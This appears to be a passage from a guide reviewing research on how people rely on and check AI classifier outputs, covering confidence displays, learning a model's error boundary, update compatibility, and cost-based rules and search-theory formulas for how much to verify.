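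Whether showing confidence helps reviewers probably depends on the quality of the scores. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify blurred photographs with help from one of three classifiers. Showing the classifier's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the most accurate classifier and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate. It made no significant difference with the third. The least accurate classifier's scores were also the least well calibrated. The researchers suspect that the poor calibration misled people, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of poor accuracy.

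In their third experiment, with 75 people, Kokje and colleagues tested a different kind of score, which showed how similar the two faces were. Adding it to the AI's answer raised accuracy by 1.13%, but it didn't help people on pairs where the AI was wrong.

### Reducing the effects

The simplest way to keep a displayed label from influencing the reviewer is to hide it until the reviewer has chosen one. The program then compares the two, accepts the label if they match, and asks for a second look if they differ. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which some people saw no label at all. In those by Matzen and colleagues and by Kokje and colleagues, these people did better on the model's mistakes than people who saw one. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues had people answer before and after seeing the label, and the final answers were more accurate on average than the first ones with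 all three classifiers. But no group saw the label from the start, so the results do not show whether judging first is better.

Reviewers who judge each message before seeing the model's label have to look again at every disagreement. Suppose a reviewer who picks the right topic 95% of the time reads 1,000 high-band messages. The reviewer will disagree with about 19 of the model's 20 errors, but also with about 49 of its correct labels. The extra time for the first judgment may be small. Desmond and colleagues' participants took 9.4 seconds per question without suggestions, compared with 8.8 and 9.1 seconds with them. Yes-or-no checks of a short message would probably save more time than those suggestions did.

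An owner who is certain to read all 3,000 messages in the low and middle bands can shuffle them, so that about 29% of the labels are wrong throughout. Shuffling doesn't reduce the number of errors found if the review reaches the end, but if it stops after 1,000 messages, a perfect reviewer will have found about 287 errors instead of the 460 found in order of confidence. Shuffling within blocks small enough to finish is therefore safer.

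Shuffling helps more when the queue is mixed, as in the plan of 800 checks in the low band and 200 random checks in the high band. If the high-band messages come last, only 2% of the labels in that stretch are wrong, and according to the cut-off formula the reviewer will probably catch only one of the four errors. If the owner shuffles all 1,000 messages and hides the scores, 37% of the labels are wrong throughout the queue, and the same reviewer should catch three of the four high-band errors but also wrongly reject about 20 correct high-band labels. None of the experiments above tested a shuffled review queue, so the size of this gain is a theoretical prediction.

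There is direct evidence for the remedy of planting items whose answers the owner already knows. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants again looked for blasts. Two thirds of their images were unlabelled, and 20% of these were blasts. The other third had known answers, which the app showed participants after each image and used to score and rank them. Blasts made up 20% of the known images for half of the groups and 50% for the other half.

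When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, people missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When blasts made up 50%, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two rates much closer. The balanced feedback also raised the share of blasts among all the images on the screen from 20% to 30%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing more blasts.

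The owner of the 10,000 messages could do something similar in the high band by adding messages with labels known to be wrong. Adding nine per 100 messages would raise the share of errors from 2% to about 10%, and adding 23 would raise it to about 20%. The program should mix them in at random and reveal each one after the reviewer's verdict. Errors found in the low band are easy to reuse, but they may differ in kind from those in the high band, and the reviewer may remember them. The share of planted errors that the reviewer misses also gives a rough miss rate, which the owner can use later to correct the estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

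Asking for probabilities helps when several people judge each item. Half of the DiagnosUs groups moved a slider to show how likely a cell was to be a blast, instead of answering yes or no. Individuals missed about as many blasts with the slider as without it. But when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's answers per image, with 20% blasts in the feedback, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of the blasts and averaged probabilities missed far fewer. Averaging takes into account the suspicions of people who were nearly persuaded that a cell was a blast but would have voted no.

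Correcting the probabilities reduced the misses further. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

where *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one, and they fitted *α* and *β* to the images with known answers. Correcting each person's answers separately made matters worse at first, because individuals then missed 58% of the blasts. The averages of these corrected answers were also too low. Among images with an average between 29% and 43%, about 75% were in fact blasts. A second correction, applied to the averages, moved many of these images above 50%, and the crowd then missed only about 9% of the blasts while raising false alarms on about 3% of the other cells.

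An owner who works alone can't average a crowd's ratings, but can still use the slider ratings to change the cut-off afterwards. In the high band, for instance, the owner could recheck every label that seemed at least 20% likely to be wrong, instead of only those that seemed more likely wrong than right. This would catch some of the errors that the stricter cut-off misses, but the owner would also recheck more correct labels.

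## Whether people learn how accurate a model is, and where

Someone who has checked a few hundred predictions has an opinion about the classifier and uses that opinion to decide what to check next. The opinion may be about the classifier's overall accuracy (its reliability) or where it fails (its error boundary). In experiments, people learned reliability roughly and with a delay. They learned the error boundary when it was simple and all the errors fell on one side of it, but otherwise learned little about it.

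### Learning overall reliability

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which 260 students identified ships on a map with help from an automated adviser. For each ship, a student picked one of six types, saw the adviser's choice, accepted or rejected it, and learned the right answer. The student then moved a slider to show how likely they thought the adviser was to be right about the next ship. Strickland and colleagues left out 20 students who did not seem to take the slider seriously.

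| Experiment | Ships per student | True reliability of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 ships |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 ships, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

The students got no warning of the changes. Their judgments moved towards the true figure but lagged and never reached it. The latest outcome strongly affected the next judgment, although it should have had almost no effect. Each block of eight or ten ships contained a fixed number of correct answers, so a correct answer made the next one, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct.

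Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's series of judgments. One of them, a beta-binomial model, treats the adviser's reliability as fixed and averages everything the student has seen:

estimate = (*p* + number right) ÷ (*p* + *q* + number seen)

Here *p* and *q* describe the student's initial belief, as if the student had already seen *p* right answers and *q* wrong ones. Every outcome counts equally, so after 100 ships a single error hardly changes the estimate.

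The delta rule moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how fast old outcomes lose influence. With *α* = 0.35, the last five outcomes carry 88% of the weight, and with *α* = 0.03, the last 23 carry about half.

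In a model of occasional revision, the student leaves the estimate alone until the evidence against it passes a threshold, and then decides whether the adviser's reliability has changed. If so, everything before the change drops out:

estimate = (*p* + number right since the last change) ÷ (*p* + *q* + number seen since the last change)

A student who learned this way would give judgments that moved in steps.

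The best-fitting model runs two delta rules, one slow and one fast. The student reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the adviser's reliability has changed. The table shows an example in which both estimates start at 75%. The learning rates (0.03 and 0.35) and the threshold (31 points) are averages for the students who began with the 90% adviser in the first experiment.

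| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap in points | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Wrong | 73% | 49% | 24 | 73% |
| Wrong | 71% | 32% | 39 | 32% |
| Right | 71% | 56% | 16 | 71% |

Two errors in a row cut the reported figure by more than half, and one correct answer restores most of it. A student who averaged all the answers, with 30 right out of 40, would go from 75% to 71% after the same two errors.

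To compare the models, Strickland and colleagues used a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. The double delta rule came first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, where one student's unusual answers changed the result. One model was clearly the best for 83% of the students, but it was not always the double delta rule. Among those students, depending on the condition, occasional revision was best for 9% to 37%, the beta-binomial average for 0% to 9%, and a model with no learning at all for 7% to 47%. The no-learning share was highest when reliability only dipped from 90% to 70% and then recovered.

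The slider may have affected the result, because it went back to 50% before every judgment and students had to move it each time. In an earlier study by Gallistel and colleagues, which favoured occasional revision, the slider stayed at the last answer. Other researchers have argued that this discouraged small corrections, because leaving the slider there took no effort.

### Judgments that do not move

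In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each used an AI for 30 tasks, ten each in grammar, travel planning and answering questions about images (7,200 trials). On every trial, people saw whether the AI had been right and then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate was exactly the same as before in 67.3% of trials, and had changed by less than five points in 76.4%.

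A person may have learned something even if their answer doesn't change. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that belief weighs as much as ten observed outcomes. By the beta-binomial formula, a right answer from the AI should raise the belief to 73% and a wrong one should lower it to 64%. After ten more outcomes, the changes are about half as large. Someone who answers in round tens would often leave the slider at 70 even though their belief had shifted. Biswas and colleagues list rounding, small unreported changes and fatigue among the possible reasons, but they cannot distinguish these from a real failure to learn using their data.

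The people who never moved the slider in 30 trials seem to have learned less. Their stated belief was on average 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The others started 30.5 points away and were still 21.1 points away at the end, after ten outcomes. The AI's results had surprised both groups equally, so the people who never moved the slider had as much reason to change their minds.

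People were more likely to change their answer after a bigger surprise. Biswas and colleagues also compared each change with the one a beta-binomial learner would have made. Over all trials, the slope of people's changes against the learner's was 0.49, which means people changed their answers about half as much as the learner would have. Among trials in which the answer changed, the slope was 0.95. This second slope overstates how well people learn because it leaves out every case in which they should have changed their answer but did not.

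An owner can keep a written tally of messages checked and labels found wrong instead of relying on an impression. The tally gives every check the same weight and does not depend on a slider. In the vessel experiments, a student with such a tally would have known the adviser's past accuracy exactly, but a long tally would have been slow to show a change in accuracy.

### Learning where the model fails

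In the vessel experiments, the adviser's errors were unrelated to the ship's features, so the students could not have learned where it failed. Most classifiers, though, make more errors on some inputs than on others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the error boundary as a function that gives "true" for each input the model gets right and "false" for each input it gets wrong. The decision boundary, by contrast, separates inputs by the label the model gives them. A user's picture of the error boundary is a similar function, but it can only use features that a person can see. If the model uses other information, two messages that look alike to the user may differ for the model.

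To test how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues built a game. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours pass along an assembly line, and an assistant called Marvin labels each one as defective or not. The player either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button that always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing, so accepting pays only where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. The game assigns the true labels at random, so players can learn where Marvin fails but not how to judge the objects themselves.

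Players learned over the rounds, and on average the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank. For example, one player had to learn that Marvin got every small circle wrong. After losing money on a small red circle, the player began to compute small red circles but went on accepting small blue ones. Several losses later, the player was computing the blue ones too, and then lost money on another small red circle. The player began to compute all small circles only after that loss. Most of this player's mistakes came before about the 45th round.

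Bansal and colleagues then varied the boundary. Players scored higher when one combination of features, such as red and square, covered all the errors than when it took two, such as red and square plus small and circular. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose, because there were more possible rules to consider. For a given number of visible features, rules that named more of them were easier for players, since they covered fewer objects.

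Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt players the most. In the version without randomness, Marvin was wrong on every object that fitted the rule and right on all others. In two other versions, it was still right on all others but wrong on only some of the objects that fitted the rule, 85% in one version and 70% in the other. Players kept improving in both, although in the 70% version fewer than half of them accepted Marvin's label in many rounds where it was right. In the last version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on 15% of the rest. The share of players who made the best choice stayed close to 50%, with almost no improvement.

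The payments may explain part of that failure. In the clean version, accepting a label outside the rule earned 4 cents every time. With 15% errors, it earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had little reason to tell the safe objects from the others. The study was also small, with 25 players in each version, and its results probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which may also have removed slow learners.

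Even so, the last version most resembles a real classifier, which makes some errors everywhere and more in certain places. In the running example, 30% of the short messages in the high band have wrong labels, compared with 1.2% of the others. This 29-point difference is much smaller than the 70-point difference that Marvin's players failed to learn, so the owner is unlikely to notice it just by working through messages.

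### Predicting the output of a real classifier

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict the output of a real image classifier that sorted pictures into baseball and other subjects. They saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw it. The classifier was more than 90% accurate overall, but the researchers chose the pictures so that it was right on 14 of the 20 in each block.

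One group saw only the picture. From the second block on, the other group also saw the four pictures most similar to it, based on the internal features of the classifier's neural network.

| Group | Correct predictions, block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Picture and, from block 2, four similar ones | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

Someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would score 14. Someone who knew it was wrong on 30% of the pictures, but guessed at random which ones, would score about 11.6. The picture-only group stayed between these two figures, so they learned little from 40 pictures with immediate feedback about which pictures the classifier got wrong.

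The similar pictures helped, but the group's best score was barely above the score for always predicting success. The pictures helped most when they belonged to the class that the classifier was about to choose, and they misled people when they did not. They also affected people's own judgment of the picture being classified. This group correctly judged whether a picture was about baseball 98.9% of the time in the first block, but only about 93% of the time in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. A reviewer who used similar items to guess where a classifier fails might therefore become worse at recognising its errors.

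People who labeled videos with an AI assistant did no better at describing its mistakes. In *Stall Catchers*, people watch videos of blood vessels and say whether the blood is flowing or stalled. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) reports that 72% of people who did this task with the assistant said they were unsure or did not know what types of errors it made. Researchers had tuned some versions of the assistant to do better on one kind of vessel than on the other, but most users of each version (62% overall) thought it made equally many errors on both.

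### How far distrust spreads

People learn some of the differences in a model's accuracy between types of input, especially when the model has been confidently wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, a person saw the system's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. After ten ordinary questions, some people saw the system get five in a row wrong with a confidence between 70% and 100%. From then on, they bet about 5 cents on average and their judgments were right 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw such errors.

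In another experiment, the questions were a mixture of trivia and mathematics, and the system made its confident errors on only one of the two types. People's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People therefore distinguished between the types, but their bets still fell more than half as much on the type where the system had done nothing unusual. The system behaved normally on both types after the five errors, so even the larger fall was a reaction to past errors.

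After a model made confident errors, the accuracy of people's decisions recovered faster than their trust. Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. With nine, people's decisions were right 72% of the time in the first stretch after the errors and 84% in the last 20 questions, but their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

Whether a model's errors fall on easy or hard tasks affects how much people rely on it less than one might expect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

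| Failures seen out of ten | Average bid | Bid that would match the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is the success rate times 50 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents, while the drop in the success rate alone would justify a fall of 20 cents. But the bids may also reflect people's doubts about the instructions they wrote for the tool, or a dislike of risk. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

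The average bid shows how much people relied on the tool overall, but it may not reflect what they learned about where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on those and more on complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. Anthis and colleagues propose a further experiment that varies how easy the pattern of errors is to notice, and they expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors follow a hidden pattern.

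### Teaching the error boundary

If people do not find the boundary themselves, someone who knows it can try to teach it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) did this with worked examples in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They assume that a person who meets a new case recalls similar examples from the lesson and does what worked there, and otherwise follows old habits. A program builds the lesson one example at a time, each time adding the example that would most reduce the errors of a person who learned in this way. If that assumption holds and people do not apply the examples too broadly, the chosen set provably reduces errors by at least 63% as much as the best possible set of the same size.

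Each of the nine examples took four steps:

1. The person answered a question.
2. The program showed the right answer, the AI's answer and whether it would have been better to leave the question to the AI.
3. The program showed two contrasting questions, together with typical words from similar ones.
4. The person wrote a rule for when to trust the AI.

The questions were about short passages from Wikipedia, which Mozannar and colleagues sorted into 11 topics, such as music or soccer. They simulated the AI so that it was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others, which meant they knew exactly where it made errors.

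After the lesson, 50 people answered 15 new questions without feedback. They could type an answer or press a button to leave the question to the AI, whose answer they could not see. Another 50 people had no lesson but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| | Taught | Untaught, AI's answer visible |
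|---|---|---|
| Score on all questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Score on questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 49% |

Taught people did better on the questions they answered themselves and worse on those they left to the AI, and the two effects cancelled out. The AI's answers scored 50.7 on the questions taught people left to it, only slightly better than the 46.7 it would have scored on all the questions, which is what handing over questions at random would be expected to give. The comparison is biased against the lesson, because untaught people could see the AI's answers and leave a question to it whenever its answer matched their own. Comparing taught people with a group that had neither the lesson nor the AI's answers would have shown the effect of the lesson alone.

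The AI in this experiment failed on every question about some topics and succeeded on every question about the others. After a lesson designed to reveal this pattern, only 25 of the 50 people taught wrote down the right rules, such as that the AI was bad at questions about a certain topic. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic, and 11 wrote something irrelevant. The 25 who wrote the right rules scored 62.8 overall, and the rest scored 53.5. Some of that gap may exist because more careful people both write better rules and answer better. In a third group, which learned from examples chosen by an older method, only 14 of 50 found the right rules.

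*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that writes rules to teach people when to rely on an AI. The program starts from records of people's answers without the AI and of when they relied on it. It looks for groups of similar cases in which people's usual habit of trusting or ignoring the AI makes them less accurate. A language model describes each group in a sentence. The program tests the description against cases just inside and outside the group, and the language model corrects it. People learn the finished rules in a training session before they start work.

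This time the AI systems were real. In a test where people looked for traffic lights in blurred images, the training raised the accuracy of people working with the AI by 5.2% compared with no training. In a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the training had no effect, and showing people the AI's recommendations without the training made them do worse. One possible reason is that people can see whether an image is dark or blurred, but find it harder to tell which questions a language model will get wrong. Teaching looks promising for some tasks, but the owner of a classifier can't assume that it will work.

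*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such notes "behavior descriptions" and has developers write them, based on tests of how a system performs on different groups of inputs. After a few hundred checks, the owner of a mailbox can write a similar note, such as "short messages: 6 wrong out of 20". Unlike a remembered impression, the note will still be accurate next month if the classifier stays the same.

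### When an update moves the boundary

Retraining a classifier can make what its users have learned about its errors obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested this in the game with Marvin. Players worked through 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so that a Marvin that had failed on blue squares, for example, now failed only on small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously labelled correctly. The first group earned more after the update. The second group earned less than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn where Marvin now failed while still trusting what they had learned before.

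The paper measures how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved the predictions every time, but the compatibility scores were only between 0.40 and 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, with little loss of performance at first but more as compatibility rose further.

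An owner who retrains the classifier on corrections from a review should not assume that it is still reliable on the topics where it was reliable before. Running the old and new versions on messages that people have already checked shows which ones the old version labeled correctly and the new version gets wrong, without any new checking. These messages must not have been used for retraining, since a classifier usually does better on examples it has learned from.

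### Too few checks to tell groups apart

Even a person with a perfect memory would struggle to learn the boundary from a few checks. Suppose the owner checks ten random messages on one topic and finds all the labels correct. This would happen 60% of the time if the classifier were 95% accurate on that topic (0.95¹⁰), and 11% of the time if it were 80% accurate (0.80¹⁰). Ten correct labels are therefore some evidence for 95% over 80%, but they don't rule out 80%.

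One error in ten is also hardly evidence either way, since it happens 32% of the time at 95% accuracy and 27% of the time at 80%. The table shows what happens if the owner calls a topic poor once the number of errors reaches a limit.

| Checks per topic | Errors needed to call the topic poor | 95% accurate topic called poor | 80% accurate topic called good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 11% |
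| 10 | 2 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 50 | 6 | 4% | 5% |

The owner needs about 50 checks per topic to separate the two levels reliably, so 20 topics would use up a budget of 1,000 checks. Dividing the messages into more topics also produces more false patterns. If the classifier is 95% accurate on each of ten topics and the owner checks ten messages from each, there is a 59% chance that at least one topic will show two or more errors and wrongly look like a weak spot.

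Weighting recent outcomes heavily makes the problem worse. An estimate from the delta rule fluctuates about as much as a simple average of (2 − *α*) ÷ *α* outcomes. That is fewer than five outcomes at the fast learning rate of 0.35, however many the person has seen. It is about 66 at the slow rate of 0.03, but then the estimate responds slowly to a real change.

### Learning only from checked items

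In the experiments on reliability and on the baseball classifier, people found out after every item whether the machine had been right, but a reviewer finds out only for the messages they check. Mozannar and colleagues likewise do not expect people to get feedback once a system is in use, so they give all of it during the lesson.

An owner who reviews messages in order of confidence, starting with the low band, finds that 46% of the labels in that band are wrong. Only 6% of the labels on the remaining 9,000 messages are wrong. If the owner's impression follows recent outcomes, as the students' judgments did, it will be far too pessimistic about the messages nobody has read.

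By contrast, the owner can overestimate the classifier's accuracy on an individual topic and never find out. Suppose there are 20 topics of equal size, and the classifier is 95% accurate on ten and 80% accurate on the other ten. The owner checks ten messages from each topic, then stops checking any topic where those messages contained no errors. On average, the owner will stop checking six of the good topics and one of the poor ones. The owner will keep checking the good topics that showed an error by bad luck, and will eventually learn that they are good. But the owner won't discover the mistake about the poor topic, which will contain about two fifths of the errors in the seven topics the owner stopped checking.

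A few random checks in every topic, including the trusted ones, would eventually expose it. If accuracy is 80%, ten more checks would turn up at least one error 89% of the time. The checks would also show whether a previously safe topic has become worse since the owner last looked.

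## Deciding how much to check

So far the review budget has been a fixed number, such as 1,000 checks. The owner of the 10,000 messages can instead set the budget by comparing what each check costs with what it saves.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check saves something only if the label is wrong and the reviewer notices. It is therefore worth making when

chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

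Suppose a check takes one minute, the owner catches 80% of the wrong labels they read, and each missed error wastes 30 minutes later, perhaps because someone has to hunt for a lost message. Then checking a label saves time on average if its chance of being wrong is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 30), or about 4.2%.

| Band | Chance of error | Expected saving per check | Cost per check | Net saving from checking the whole band |
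|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46% | 11.0 minutes | 1 minute | 167 hours |
| Middle | 20% | 4.8 minutes | 1 minute | 127 hours |
| High | 2% | 0.5 minutes | 1 minute | −61 hours |

The owner should check the low and middle bands, which takes 50 hours, but not the high band. Checking the high band would save time overall only if a missed error led to more than 62.5 minutes of lost time.

The rule works best on the smallest groups whose error rate the owner knows. The 200 short messages in the high band have a 30% error rate, so each check saves 7.2 minutes on average, and the owner should read them all. Under the same time assumptions, it would also be worth reading the messages that Kulesza and colleagues' program approved by copying, since 8% of those approvals were wrong. A long message in the middle band isn't worth checking if it takes five minutes, because the expected saving is only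 4.8 minutes. If there isn't time for every worthwhile check, the owner should start with those that save the most time per minute of checking.

The 80% catch rate is a simplification. The reviewer in the earlier example of the prevalence effect caught only 17% of the errors in the high band, which raises the cut-off there to about 19%. That reviewer also rejected some correct labels. If each wrong rejection also wastes 30 minutes, a check saves a net of about 8 minutes in the low band and 1.6 in the middle band, so both are still worth checking.

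The rule counts only the errors that checks fix, so it leaves out what a few random checks of high-confidence predictions can reveal.

### How long to check one output

A reader can check a short message at a glance, but a medical record or a report written by a language model can take a minute or an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses search theory to work out how long a reader should spend. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed this theory for the US Navy in the 1940s to plan searches for hidden targets.

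Suppose a draft contains a serious error with probability *q*. If there is one, a reader who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *κ* is 5 minutes, the reader finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. An error that the reader finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one that they miss costs *c* minutes later.

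After *V* minutes, another minute of reading finds the error with a probability of about (*q*/*κ*) × e^(−*V*/*κ*), and finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The reader should stop when the expected saving falls to one minute, which is what the extra minute costs. Solving for *V* gives

best checking time = *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below the threshold *q*†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best checking time is zero.

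In Lijo's example, *κ* is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed error loses 600 minutes, so the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. The reader should spend 15.8 minutes on a draft with a 20% chance of an error, 4.3 minutes on one with a 2% chance, and no time on one with a 0.5% chance. As long as the chance of an error stays above the threshold, each tenfold drop in it cuts the checking time by 11.5 minutes.

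A reader who follows this formula stops checking when the chance that an error remains has fallen to the threshold, and so lets through an error in 0.85% of drafts, whether the original error rate was 2% or 20%. A better drafting program therefore makes checking faster but the final drafts no more accurate, until its error rate drops below the threshold and the reader stops checking altogether.

### Why underestimating errors makes work faster and worse

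The table uses the same costs to show what happens when the reader assumes the wrong error rate. The total is the expected cost of missed errors plus the time spent checking and repairing.

| True error rate | Rate the reader believes | Time spent checking | Checking and repair | Drafts let through with an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15.8 min | 17.7 min | 0.85% | 22.8 min |
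| 20% | 2% | 4.3 min | 5.4 min | 8.5% | 56.3 min |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 min | 4.4 min | 0.85% | 9.5 min |
| 2% | 20% | 15.8 min | 16.0 min | 0.08% | 16.5 min |

The reader who believes 2% when the truth is 20% finishes 12 minutes sooner than the other reader but misses ten times as many errors. This reader stops when one more minute of checking would still have saved about ten minutes. Measured only by working time, this reader would seem more productive.

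If the reader underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, and still checks for some time, the expected loss is

*κ* × (*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

Underestimating by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per draft, and overestimating by a factor of ten (*m* = 0.1) loses 7.0 minutes. Overestimating loses less because each unnecessary minute of checking wastes at most a minute.

A reader whose belief is accurate can still check too little if someone else bears the loss from missed errors. Suppose the reader bears only 60 of the 600 minutes. Their threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so with a 20% error rate they check for 3.5 minutes and let errors through in 10% of drafts. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this conflict between a worker and an employer. They prove that a fully rational worker may hand tasks to an AI and check too little for the employer's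 good, even when the AI raises the basic rate of success. In their model, the worker's payoff is linear in the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is either all or none, and a small difference in skill at spotting errors can switch the worker from one to the other.

In an experiment that Lijo discusses, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, while those without GPT-4 took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have seen little reason to check because the experiment had low stakes. The published evidence can't always separate these two explanations.

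### What the search model assumes

Lijo's formulas rest on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters.
- The chance of finding it follows the exponential curve above.
- A repaired draft is correct.
- The reader minimises the expected total time, including the later cost of missed errors.
- The reader sets the checking time in advance and does not stop at the first error.

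The model also leaves out false alarms. These would add repair time but let through no more errors.

The main conclusion does not depend on the exponential curve. Lijo proves that, whatever the curve, a reader who believes errors are rarer never has reason to check for longer, so underestimating the error rate never makes the work slower or more accurate. In 12 simulated comparisons with two other curves, underestimating the rate made the work faster and less accurate in 11 and changed nothing in one.

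The exact figures hold less generally. With those other curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of errors let through is no longer constant. If the reader stops at the first error, the share let through is 0.84% at an error rate of 2% and 0.60% at 30%, so a better drafting program leads to slightly more missed errors. The share also stops being constant if a complete check is possible, as when the reader can look up all nine figures in a brief.

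Lijo tried a task of this kind on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the stated rate was true, the reviewer checked either nothing or all nine figures in 96% of cases. At 2% it usually checked nothing, and from 10% up it always checked everything. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. This is evidence about one model that was given the time values in its instructions, not about people.

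### Whether people check more when errors are more common

The evidence from people agrees with the direction of the search model but doesn't test its formula. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a program recommending one of the two. Its advice was correct 65% of the time for half of the participants and 90% for the rest, and they knew from the instructions roughly how reliable it was. Participants took 17.2 seconds on average to make a correct decision with the less reliable program and 14.3 seconds with the more reliable one.

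Decision time is an indirect measure of checking, since people also need time to understand the mission and choose. Two levels of reliability are also too few to tell whether checking time follows a logarithm. Gegoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, with a swarm of vehicles, that measured checking more directly. People accepted more advice without checking it when the program was 90% reliable than when it was 70% reliable.

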